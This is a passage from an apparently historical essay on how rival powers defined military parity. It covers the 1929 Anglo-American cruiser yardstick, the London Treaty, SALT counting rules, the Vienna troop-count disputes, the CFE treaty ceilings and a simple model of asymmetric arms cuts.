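| 5 years | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.86 |
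| 15 years | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 years | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The Board assumed that ships wear out slowly at first and quickly at the end, while Jones's formula, which came from the same navy in the same summer, reduces their value at a steady rate. For a ten-year-old cruiser of 7,000 tons with 6-inch guns, Jones's formula gives 7,000 × 0.80 × 0.96, or about 5,380 tons, and the Board's gives about 6,020. One new 10,000-ton cruiser is therefore worth 1.9 of these ships under Jones's formula and 1.7 under the Board's.

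The gun factor was even more open to argument. Jones set it so close to 1 because 6-inch guns fired faster and were as effective at normal battle ranges. Price gives the rates as nine shots a minute for the 6-inch gun and three for the 8-inch. Rear Admiral Reeves of the General Board considered the 8-inch gun "overwhelmingly superior" in range. Jones fought hard for 8-inch cruisers, although by his own figure their guns added only about 4 per cent. He argued for them mainly on the basis of their long cruising range and ability to survive damage, which his formula allowed for only through displacement.

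Fanning reports that the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, thought one large cruiser was worth between two and a half and four and a half small ones. By Jones's formula, a new large cruiser was worth only 1.5 new 7,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns. So each side gave more weight than the other did to the ships it had fewer of, like the planners in the earlier example of warships and submarines. Each side's values also helped its case. The United States would need fewer large cruisers to match Britain if each one counted for more, and would need more of them if British small cruisers counted for nearly as much as large ones.

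MacDonald could not check the American calculations, because Jones and the Board kept their values from the British. In August he complained that under the secret formula, eight extra large cruisers and the bigger guns on ten others seemed to add only a tenth to American strength. He compared the two governments to the fox and the stork, who each served dinner in a dish only one of them could eat from. Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, had doubted from the start that the experts could agree. The press report *Dawes' Naval "Yardstick"* quotes him as saying he would expect a joint commission of naval officers to fail.

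### The meeting of 11 September

MacDonald made the largest concession. In July he asked for 60 British cruisers, ten fewer than his predecessors had wanted, and on 8 August he lowered the figure to 50. By the end of the month he put their total at 339,000 tons, because he had decided to replace more of the old ships than the Americans expected. Stimson protested that this changed everything. Under the Board's formula, a new cruiser counted for twice as much as a 20-year-old one of the same size.

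The General Board's answer was an American fleet of 21 large cruisers, the ten existing ships of the Omaha class (about 7,000 tons each, with 6-inch guns) and 58,500 tons of new 6-inch cruisers. By Hall's account, this also came to 339,000 tons. The Board had not used a yardstick. Hoover summoned its members to the White House on 11 September and had their secretary, Captain Ghormley, apply one there. Counting age and displacement cut the number of new 6-inch cruisers from about eight to five, and adding the gun factor cut it to four and a half.

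Hoover took this to mean that the navy accepted the smaller fleet as parity. That afternoon the Board said it had only confirmed his arithmetic. After visits from officials that evening, it accepted 21 large cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new small cruisers, totaling about 315,000 tons.

The yardstick took about 24,000 tons, or 7 per cent, off the American figure. MacDonald had already given up 20 of the 70 cruisers that Britain had asked for in 1927. In June, Gibson had suggested that each side state its minimum, after which the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result thus achieved". Hall concludes that the yardstick had become a way of justifying a settlement rather than a basis for one. Stimson later recalled that Jones dismissed it at the White House as camouflage.

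It was still useful because it allowed two governments to call unequal tonnages equal, but only when the gap was small. By September the main difference was whether three of the American ships would be large cruisers or, as Stimson put it in another U.S. State Department telegram, about four smaller ones. In November Dawes told journalists at a dinner that the two countries were 30,000 cruiser tons apart, out of 2,400,000 tons of warships, the Evening Post's *America and Britain* (1929) reported.

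### The price of a large cruiser

The powers settled the matter at the London Naval Conference between January and April 1930. The United States accepted 18 large cruisers to Britain's 15. Hoover announced that American cruisers could total 339,000 tons if the United States copied the British mix, or 323,000 if it built the additional large ones. At 10,000 tons for each large cruiser, this left the following tonnage for small ones:

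| American large cruisers | Total cruiser tonnage | Left for 6-inch cruisers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (General Board, September 1929) | 315,000 | 105,000 |
| 18 (London Treaty) | 323,000 | 143,000 |
| 15 (London Treaty, British mix) | 339,000 | 189,000 |

The treaty let the United States give up three large cruisers, or 30,000 tons, in exchange for another 46,000 tons of small ones. Each large cruiser was therefore worth about 15,300 tons of small ones, or 2.2 cruisers of 7,000 tons. That ratio is between Jones's 1.5 and the bottom of MacDonald's range, 2.5.

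The treaty replaced three of the large cruisers in the Board's figures with 38,000 tons of small ones, or about 12,700 tons for each. This differs from the earlier rate, whereas a fixed formula applied to new ships would give the same rate both times. The negotiators agreed on a rate of exchange by bargaining rather than by measuring what the ships could do.

### Japan and the powers outside

Britain objected to three more American cruisers mainly because of Japan. The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American total in cruisers and other smaller warships, instead of the 60 per cent it had accepted for battleships. MacDonald pointed out that if the United States built 23 large cruisers, Japan could claim 16, one more than Britain would have. With 18 American ships, Japan's claim would fall to 13, and the British hoped to bring it down to 12. Braisted found no sign in the American naval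 papers that Jones or the Board had thought seriously about this.

Japan also had a practical reason for wanting a higher ratio. *Naval Parity*, a press report from September 1929, put Japan's cruiser fleet at 212,000 tons. Sixty per cent of 339,000 tons is about 203,000, so Japan would have had to scrap ships under the old ratio. At 70 per cent, it could have had 237,000 tons and kept building.

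The American senator David Reed and the Japanese diplomat Matsudaira Tsuneo privately worked out a compromise. It kept Japan near 60 per cent in large cruisers, raised it to about 70 per cent in small cruisers and destroyers, and gave it equality in submarines. Admiral William Pratt, the chief American naval adviser, accepted the deal because he did not expect Congress to pay for a fleet up to the old ratio by 1936 anyway.

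France and Italy signed parts of the treaty but not the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Article 21, the escalator clause, was meant to address the risk that they might build more. If Britain, the United States or Japan thought that new ships built by a country outside the limits threatened its security, it could announce an increase in its own tonnage and give its reasons. The other two could then increase theirs in proportion. Britain could therefore respond to a French or Italian programme without leaving the treaty, but this would also raise the limits for the United States and Japan, so rivalry in the Mediterranean could spread to the Pacific.

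In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. It demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and walked out of a second London conference in January 1936 when they refused. The limits on total tonnage expired at the end of that year. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited individual ships but not fleets. They agreed to lay down no cruiser above 8,000 tons and no battleship below 17,500 tons until 1943, a gap meant to prevent a race in ships of intermediate size.

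### Restraint or redirection?

Hoover claimed that the London Treaty had brought the "final abolition of competition in naval arms between the greatest naval powers". He estimated that the United States would spend $550 million to $650 million on new ships over six years, compared with $1.4 billion to $1.75 billion for parity at the level Britain had wanted in 1927. But the American delegates had rejected that level at Geneva, partly because the public would not have paid for it, so Hoover was comparing his estimate with the cost of a fleet that the United States was unlikely to build.

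The case for a real saving is stronger for battleships than for cruisers. Under the London Treaty, the three navies were to scrap nine battleships, about 230,000 tons in all, and put off replacing 16 or 17 more. For cruisers, parity meant a large American increase, since the US Navy had only ten modern cruisers in service in September 1929. As MacDonald told Dawes, most of America's cruiser strength was "in a programme", while Britain's was already afloat.

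A rough comparison of tonnage suggests that the treaties did more than redirect the race from battleships to cruisers. In 1921 the General Board wanted 475,000 more tons of capital ships than the Washington Treaty allowed, while the American cruiser programme of 1929 came to a little over 300,000 tons. Even if the treaty had caused all of those cruisers, they would have replaced less than two-thirds of the tonnage it ruled out. However, Congress might never have paid for the Board's battleships, and the comparison leaves out the carriers, submarines and destroyers that the powers also built.

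Hall dates the low point in relations between Britain and the United States to the months after Geneva, so trying to define parity worsened the rivalry before easing it. Relations improved in 1929 in large part because MacDonald believed the two countries would not fight. Dawes, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a letter in which Gibson explained that MacDonald disregarded any possibility of such a war and so saw no need to balance the fleets exactly. The yardstick became workable once Britain no longer cared much about an exact balance, whereas two years earlier the minister in charge of its navy had flatly refused to let the United States have more large cruisers.

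Hall concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry but allowed Britain to hand naval supremacy to the United States with very little friction, under the name of parity. The agreed numbers settled much less for Japan. Braisted thinks the London Treaty helped the US Navy mainly by holding back Japanese cruiser building while the Americans caught up. Some Japanese naval officers had opposed the treaty from the start, and a limit that gave their rival time to overtake them was unlikely to change their minds.

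## How did the Cold War blocs argue over who was ahead?

Early in the Cold War, American officials often had to guess how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could deliver, because it kept its bases closed to outsiders. The naval powers of the 1920s, by contrast, knew roughly how many ships their rivals had and argued about what those ships were worth.

### Gaps that did not exist

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, and politicians warned of a "bomber gap". U-2 spy planes began flying over Soviet airfields in July 1956 and found far fewer aircraft than the forecasts implied. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans worried instead about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could fly from one country to the other in about half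 an hour. Analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency in 1960 on the "missile gap". By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States already had.

Both gaps were factual errors about a single dimension, and better photographs corrected them. Time's *arms control another missile gap* compared a later fear that Soviet warheads would outnumber American ones to the worry of 1960. Both fears rested on forecasts. But the magazine also described a long dispute, which photographs could not have settled, over whether very powerful warheads are better than larger numbers of small ones.

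### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

By 1972 both governments had spy satellites, and they largely agreed on the facts. That May, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). A treaty restricted defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers (ICBM silos and submarine launch tubes).

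| Measure | United States | Soviet Union | Who was ahead | Limited in 1972? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| Submarine launch tubes (maximum) | 710 | 950 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,359 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| Warheads and bombs (mid-1972) | about 5,700 | about 2,500 | United States | No |
| Long-range bombers | more | fewer | United States | No |
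| Missile throw-weight | less | more | Soviet Union | Only indirectly |

Under the protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (1972), a side could reach its submarine maximum only by retiring older launchers one for one, so the separate maximums add up to more than the totals. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles, or 1,710 in total. To reach its maximum of 710 submarine missiles, it had to give up 54 older launchers.

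Throw-weight is the weight a missile can carry towards its target, including the warheads. Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, Americans saw the huge Soviet payloads as a possible threat even to missiles in hardened silos. Edward Rowny, a general who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in the later talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Edward L. Rowny* that the Soviet Union led by about 3.5 to 1 during Jimmy Carter's presidency. Rowny resigned in protest at the resulting treaty, so he had reason to stress this measure, but few people disputed the Soviet lead in throw-weight.

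Each government could therefore show that it was behind, using figures that its rival accepted. The Soviet Union had 38 per cent more missile launchers, and the United States had more than twice as many warheads and bombs. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that Nixon accepted fewer launchers because the United States led in missile technology and long-range bombers. A Department of Defense history similarly explains that the higher Soviet ceiling kept the two arsenals roughly equivalent. The negotiators had balanced one dimension against another without stating how much of one offset the other.

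The two sides did try to limit the size of missiles. According to the official American account, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), neither side could convert launchers for light or older ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. The main purpose was to stop the Soviet Union from adding to its SS-9s, its largest missiles. Silos were harder to agree on. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, recalls that Brezhnev first offered to allow no changes to silos at all. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, withdrew the offer and insisted on a 15 per cent increase. Increasing both the depth and diameter of a silo by 15 per cent increases its volume by 52 per cent. The Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, told the same meeting that the new Soviet missiles would have three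 or four times the throw-weight of the ones they replaced.

### How warheads escaped the limit

The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers and counted each one once, however many warheads its missile carried. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, this left both sides free to fit multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, so their silos held 1,650 warheads instead of 550. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* puts the US total of deployed nuclear weapons at 6,784 in 1973 and 7,940 in 1974, an increase of 17 per cent.

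The freeze did not create MIRVs, although this looks like substitution. The talks were due to begin in the autumn of 1968 but started a year late. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the United States successfully tested MIRVs during the delay, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The US government therefore had little reason to bargain its lead away. In August 1972, Senator Edmund Muskie complained that earlier agreements had often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered" (Congressional Record, 1972). He also pointed out that MIRVs were designed to get through large missile defences, which the two countries had just agreed not to build. The programme went ahead even though that agreement had largely removed its original purpose.

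The exemption later helped the Soviet Union. Larger missiles can carry more warheads, so once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, they could turn their lead in throw-weight into a lead in ICBM warheads. Rowny put that lead at about 6,000 warheads to 2,000. The Soviet Union kept 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, which could carry ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all. It could have aimed two at each of the 1,054 American ICBM silos and had 972 left over. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully before the agreement.

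### Equal numbers of what?

Senator Henry Jackson had objected to the unequal launcher totals from the start. A Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) makes the main argument, that "you cannot freeze technology" and that technology cannot substitute for numbers. A rival can copy a technical advantage, as happened with MIRVs, while a treaty fixes a numerical disadvantage for its whole term.

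Jackson's amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration supported the amendment, and the Senate adopted it by 56 to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. In the same weeks, according to the editorial, a Pentagon spokesman said that since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". The administration was therefore seeking parity in numbers, where the United States trailed, while trying to stay ahead in technology.

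The amendment's word "intercontinental" mattered because the two governments disagreed about which weapons to count. The United States had nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers, and many of them could reach Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators wanted to count these forward-based systems, arguing that a weapon able to hit the Soviet Union was strategic wherever it was launched from. American negotiators replied that the aircraft were there to defend allies, and that the Soviet Union had its own medium-range weapons aimed at those allies. The disagreement arose from geography, since the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States.

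*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes equal numbers of long-range missiles and bombers as a main American aim in the next round of talks. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* passed on a Soviet draft of November 1974 that instead based the new agreement on "equality and equal security". Equal security could mean extra Soviet weapons to make up for American bases, British and French missiles, or China. That month Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in total, and left out the American forward-based systems.

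The SALT II treaty of 1979 counted a launcher as an ICBM launcher only if its missile could fly further than 5,500 kilometres. That is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union, according to the treaty text held by the Federation of American Scientists. A missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres could destroy Paris or Bonn but would not count as an ICBM.

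Another SALT II rule covered MIRVs, because satellites cannot see how many warheads a closed missile carries. If either side had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, missiles with one warhead and missiles with several stood in similar silos, and the Soviet Union agreed to count all of the launchers as having MIRVs. This overstated the Soviet force, but it avoided a dispute that neither side could have settled by satellite. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries broadly kept to its limits for several years.

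Officials also needed a word for a balance between forces that differed so much. Nixon spoke of sufficiency in 1969, Schlesinger of essential equivalence in 1974, and Carter's Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, of a countervailing strategy in 1980. In 1981 the political scientist Warner Schilling made fun of these terms with the subtitle "The Search for Sufficiently Equivalent Countervailing Parity" for an article in *International Security*.

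According to an analysis of Schlesinger's position in the Congressional Record, essential equivalence did not require complete symmetry, but the asymmetries could not all favour the Soviet Union. Read literally, this condition rules out only a Soviet lead in every asymmetry, because it includes no rule for weighing a lead in warheads against a deficit in throw-weight. Schlesinger was stricter about one dimension, the ability to threaten the other side's forces. He held that the Soviet Union should not be able to threaten major parts of the American force unless the United States could pose a comparable threat.

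### Is enough better than equal?

Other officials and analysts thought most of these comparisons were irrelevant. Their argument goes back to 1946, when Bernard Brodie wrote that "if retaliation is accepted no victory is worth it". *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, 2013) compares this with a lesser-known book of the same year by William Borden, who expected a nuclear war to be a duel between air bases that one side could win by a surprise attack. Which of them was right depends on whether enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate.

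The difference can be put in a simple formula. If a country has N warheads, a share s would survive a surprise attack, and a share p of the survivors would get through, it can retaliate with

R = N × s × p

Suppose A has 2,000 warheads, 60 per cent would survive a first strike, and 80 per cent of the survivors would reach their targets. A can retaliate with 960. B has 6,000 warheads, but only 10 per cent would survive, so at the same arrival rate it can retaliate with 480. If 200 arriving warheads are more than any government would accept, neither side can gain by attacking, and B's threefold lead in warheads makes no difference. Under the doctrine of sufficiency, each side asks whether it has enough. Both sides can have enough, even though they can't both be ahead on the same measure.

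Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's 1968 estimates show why extra weapons added little. He calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads landing on the Soviet Union would kill 30 per cent of its people and destroy 76 per cent of its industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise deaths to 39 per cent and industrial damage to only 77 per cent.

Under sufficiency, a government should also want its rival's forces to be able to survive an attack, because that makes both sides safer. In a foreword to Colby and Gerson's book, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls McNamara telling senators that he was glad the Soviet Union was building such forces. When some asked why he did not prefer the enemy to be vulnerable, he answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they feared losing their weapons to an American attack.

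Doubts about the exact balance matter much less when the question is whether an arsenal is sufficient. Hubert Humphrey told the Senate in August 1972 that the United States had a clear advantage under one set of projections and virtual equality under another, and that its arsenal was sufficient under either. Senators could accept that conclusion without deciding which set was right.

Robert Kennedy, an analyst at the US Army War College, combined three balances into an overall one, covering long-range nuclear, tactical nuclear and conventional forces (Kennedy, Fair and colleagues, 1977). He weighted each in inverse proportion to its destructive power. Conventional forces counted most, because governments can credibly threaten to send an aircraft carrier to a crisis but can rarely make a credible threat to start a nuclear war. Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had made its real gains in conventional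 forces. The other three essays in the same collection, *Essays on Measures of the Strategic Balance*, show how little analysts agreed on weights, even though all four writers had worked at the same institute. Two stress tactical nuclear weapons, and one treats long-range nuclear forces as the critical component.

### Perceptions, allies and crises

A rival can undermine sufficiency by reducing s, the share of warheads that survives its attack. If A builds accurate missiles that cut B's surviving share from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, B's retaliation falls from 480 warheads to 192, just below the threshold. This is why throw-weight and accuracy matter much more than total megatonnage on its own. In the late 1970s, critics of SALT feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs and leave a president with little choice but to attack Soviet cities from submarines, inviting an attack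 on American cities in return. Time's article on the new missile gap answered that the number, variety and wide dispersal of American weapons made a disarming attack extremely difficult. The threat to the ICBMs was real, but the submarines kept s well above zero.

The United States had promised its allies that it would use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union overran Western Europe. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in return, keeping that promise would have been suicidal, so European governments had reason to doubt it. Schelling notes that some analysts therefore thought there could be "too much stability". Schlesinger argued that many foreign leaders acted on what "they perceive the strategic nuclear balance to be". If an ally believes the country with more launchers is stronger, extra launchers affect the ally's behaviour even if they would make no difference in a war.

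This is a serious reply, but it supports less than its advocates wanted. *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options* describes Schlesinger's own remedy as a set of plans for small nuclear attacks that might end a war before it reached the cities. He told Congress that the change in targeting was "quite separable from" the size of the force. The credibility problem was therefore a reason for different plans and more varied weapons, but not particularly for equal totals. American officials were also partly responsible for the perceptions, because they kept telling the world that the number of launchers showed who was ahead. Kennedy accepted that perceptions had some influence but warned that acting on them could lead to an expensive search for "a meaningless superiority".

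American policy never chose between the two views. It planned for enough weapons to retaliate and negotiated for equal numbers.

### After New START

The last treaty in this line, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) explains that it dropped the layers of sublimits in earlier treaties and let each country choose its own mix of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers. Its counting rule still misstated real strength, because each bomber counted as one warhead although some could carry as many as 20, but both countries understood the rule and accepted it.

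On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended data exchanges, but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for one more year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead of extending the old one, but the two countries had no successor ready, so no treaty limited their long-range nuclear forces.

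The American research organisation CNA (2019) had studied this situation in advance. It expected that either country could add hundreds of warheads, but that neither could change the balance much if the other did the same. Both would still have a reason to add some as insurance, and without exchanges of data they would be more likely to plan for the worst. CNA proposed that each country pledge to keep to the old limits as long as the other did. It also considered whether the United States should return to sufficiency, rather than parity, as the measure of how many weapons it needs.

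### Counting soldiers in Vienna

The argument over armies in Europe was cruder, because the two sides did not even agree on the number of soldiers. NATO, the American-led alliance, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on 30 October 1973 about cutting their forces in Central Europe. They first disagreed over the name, which NATO gave as "mutual and balanced force reductions" and the Soviet delegation gave without "balanced". *MBFR* (Hess, 1978) reports that NATO eventually agreed to drop the word from the official title.

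The Soviet side objected to the word because it held that a balance already existed. The Pact therefore proposed cuts of about 17 per cent on each side, which would keep the existing ratio (Brady, 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). NATO believed the Pact had many more troops and wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops.

American officials had trouble with their own figures before the talks began. In July 1973 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) raised its estimate of Soviet troops in the area from 390,000 to about 460,000. One American option would have cut 34,000 American troops and left the two sides with equal forces stationed on allied soil. The new estimate raised the Soviet cut this required from 83,000 to 153,000. Two of Kissinger's staff called the larger cut ridiculous and told him that the data were "turning to jelly", in a memorandum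 printed in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a chapter of the State Department's published documents.

Another option was for the two superpowers to cut their forces by the same percentage until the alliances were level. This could work because an equal percentage would take more men from the larger Soviet force. But under the new estimate, the required percentage rose from about 15 to between 35 and 50, and the American cut rose from 32,000 men to between 60,000 and 100,000. The CIA had just changed its estimate by 18 per cent, much more than some of the cuts under discussion, such as the 5 per cent suggested by the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

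As a first step, the West settled on a US withdrawal of 29,000 men without their equipment and a Soviet withdrawal of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. Each country would withdraw about 15 per cent of its troops in the area, so NATO could call the offer equal. Kissinger doubted that any Soviet negotiator could persuade the Politburo to accept it. The British defence minister, Lord Carrington, would have preferred to measure combat effectiveness, but the Americans wanted numbers.

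In June 1976 the Pact produced its own figures for the first time, and they showed near equality:

| Source of the count | Pact ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| NATO estimate | more than 960,000 | more than 260,000 |
| Warsaw Pact | 805,000 | 105,000 |

NATO would have had to cut about 91,000 men. In 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accepted the Pact's figures. If NATO's estimate was right, the Pact could then have removed 105,000 men, declared that it had reached parity, and still had about 855,000.

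Part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. Brady reports that NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, whereas the Pact counted everyone who did work normally done by ground forces. A uniformed soldier doing some other job appeared in NATO's total and could be missing from the Pact's. NATO asked for figures down to the level of divisions to find where the totals differed. The Pact refused, calling this an attempt to extract information about its force structure. When both sides updated their figures in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

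The dispute over the missing 150,000 men blocked an agreement that neither side wanted very badly. Brady says the West used the talks partly to resist pressure in Congress to bring American troops home without any Soviet concession. The Pact had joined in exchange for a separate conference on European security. It also wanted to limit the West German army, which made up nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. The two sides came close to a compromise on that, because limits were easier to negotiate than facts. In 1979 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, suggested that no country should supply more than half of its alliance's forces, and the Pact proposed a similar rule the next year. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

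### The rival tables of 1988 and 1989

As the Vienna talks wound down, each alliance published its own count of the forces in Europe. The figures from NATO's report of November 1988 and the Pact's reply two months later appear in Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. They give the following ratios:

| | Pact strength for each 1.0 of NATO, by NATO's count | By the Pact's count |
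|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| Tanks | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Artillery, rockets and mortars | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Combat aircraft | 2.1 | 0.95 |
| Helicopters | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 2.4 | 0.6 |

NATO's count put the Warsaw Pact ahead in every category, while the Pact's count put each side ahead in some. Much of the difference came from what each side chose to include. NATO left out naval personnel, of whom it had about twice as many as the Pact. It counted guns of 100 millimetres and above, while the Pact started at 75 millimetres, where NATO had many more. Only the Pact counted light tanks. According to the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*, NATO also excluded land weapons in storage because it could not count the Pact's.

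Each of these rules helped the side that chose it, though none is absurd. Earlier in 1988, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research body in London, had published different figures, in which NATO had slightly more troops than the Pact (2.34 million to 2.14 million) but far fewer tanks.

The Warsaw Pact reported that it had 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. Its count of NATO's tanks was nearly twice NATO's own. Both alliances agreed that the Pact had many more tanks, but they disagreed about whether NATO's aircraft, helicopters and anti-tank weapons made up for the difference. The Pact's defence ministers argued that armed forces were "an integral organism" and had to be judged as a whole.

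Soviet commanders may have sincerely believed that NATO was ahead. Bluth, a professor of international studies who used East German military archives, found that they saw the balance shifting towards the West in the 1980s. A Pact document from 1987 listed 71 divisions and 76 brigades for NATO, against 73 and 16 for the Pact, and concluded that NATO was 1.5 times as strong. If three brigades equal a division, the ratio is only 1.23, and the rest of the difference comes from an adjustment for the smaller size of Pact divisions. Because the document was internal, it is better evidence of fear than a press release would be. However, its purpose was to explain a new military doctrine, so the officers who wrote it also had a reason to slant the comparison.

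By then neither side wanted another argument about totals. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said in January 1989 that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". NATO, which had also once wanted an agreed baseline, now put more emphasis on limits for each category of weapon and ways to check compliance.

### A treaty without a verdict

New talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. It gave each alliance the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains:

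| Class of equipment | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The list covered both sides' complaints. NATO worried about tanks and artillery, which an army needs to seize and hold ground, and the Pact had complained about aircraft and helicopters. The treaty set a separate limit for each class and never combined them in an index, so nobody had to decide how many helicopters were worth a tank.

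Equal ceilings also made the dispute over the starting figures much less important, because both alliances would end up with no more than 20,000 tanks whichever count was right. By NATO's count, the Pact would have had to remove 31,500 tanks, while NATO was already below the limit. By the Pact's count, the Pact would have had to remove 39,470 and NATO 10,690. On either count, the Pact had to cut far more than NATO.

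The Vienna talks had also aimed at a common ceiling, so the ceiling alone does not explain the success. Tanks are easier to count than soldiers, whose jobs and uniforms can differ. The CFE negotiators also wrote definitions that settled several old quarrels. Artillery, for example, meant guns of 100 millimetres and above, as NATO had wanted. Each country declared its equipment every year by unit and location, and inspectors from the other countries could visit to check the declaration. They also watched surplus weapons being destroyed. Soviet governments had long treated such visits as spying, an objection that later negotiators would also face.

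Politics probably mattered more than the treaty's design. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev had announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe without waiting for a treaty. During the negotiations, communist governments fell across the region, and several of the new governments asked Soviet troops to leave. A Soviet leadership that still wanted to keep its advantage in tanks could have rejected the same treaty. The treaty turned Soviet willingness to reduce forces into cuts that others could check. By November 1995, the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

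A country could comply fully with the treaty and still grow stronger. The treaty left out navies, which the Pact had always wanted to count, as well as nuclear weapons and everything east of the Urals. It set no limits on troops, although the parties made separate political commitments about them in 1992, and it counted an old tank the same as a new one.

Some of the gaps caused trouble almost at once. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved thousands of tanks and guns beyond the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred army units to its naval infantry and claimed their equipment was exempt. The other parties objected, and in June 1991 the Soviet government agreed to count the disputed units and to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals.

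A longer dispute concerned the flanks, the northern and southern areas where the treaty set lower limits to prevent a build-up near Norway and Turkey. Russia wanted more equipment in the North Caucasus, especially after it went to war in Chechnya in 1994, and the parties relaxed the limits in 1996.

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its former members later joined NATO, so equality between two groups of states no longer described the real military balance. In 1999 the parties signed a revised treaty with limits for each country, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it too.

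## Can many dimensions make restraint easier?

The CFE treaty required very unequal cuts without weighing one class of weapon against another. Having many dimensions can also help more directly, because two governments that fear different weapons can each give up what the other fears most.

Take the two earlier fleets, with 10 heavy warships and 4 submarines for A, and 6 and 7 for B. A's planners give warships a weight of 0.3 and submarines 0.7, while B's planners use 0.7 and 0.3. Now A scraps two warships and B scraps two submarines. By A's weights, A has lost 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and B has lost 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, so the balance has moved 0.8 in A's favour. By B's weights, it has moved 0.8 in B's favour. Further cuts continue the pattern:

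| Cuts | A's fleet | B's fleet | A's position by A's weights | B's position by B's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 4) | (6, 7) | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| 2 warships for 2 submarines | (8, 4) | (6, 5) | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| 4 warships for 3 submarines | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 warships for 5 submarines | (4, 4) | (6, 2) | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Here the two governments become equal by scrapping seven vessels, whereas matching each other on every dimension meant building seven. If they continue to the last row, each believes it is ahead, which is impossible in a race with one dimension.

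Suppose A scraps x warships and B scraps y submarines, and their weights on warships are w for A and v for B. A gains (1 − w)y − wx, and B gains vx − (1 − v)y. Both gain if

w/(1 − w) < y/x < v/(1 − v)

In the example, any rate between 0.43 and 2.33 submarines per warship works. If the two governments used the same weights, no rate would work, because one side's gain would be the other's loss.

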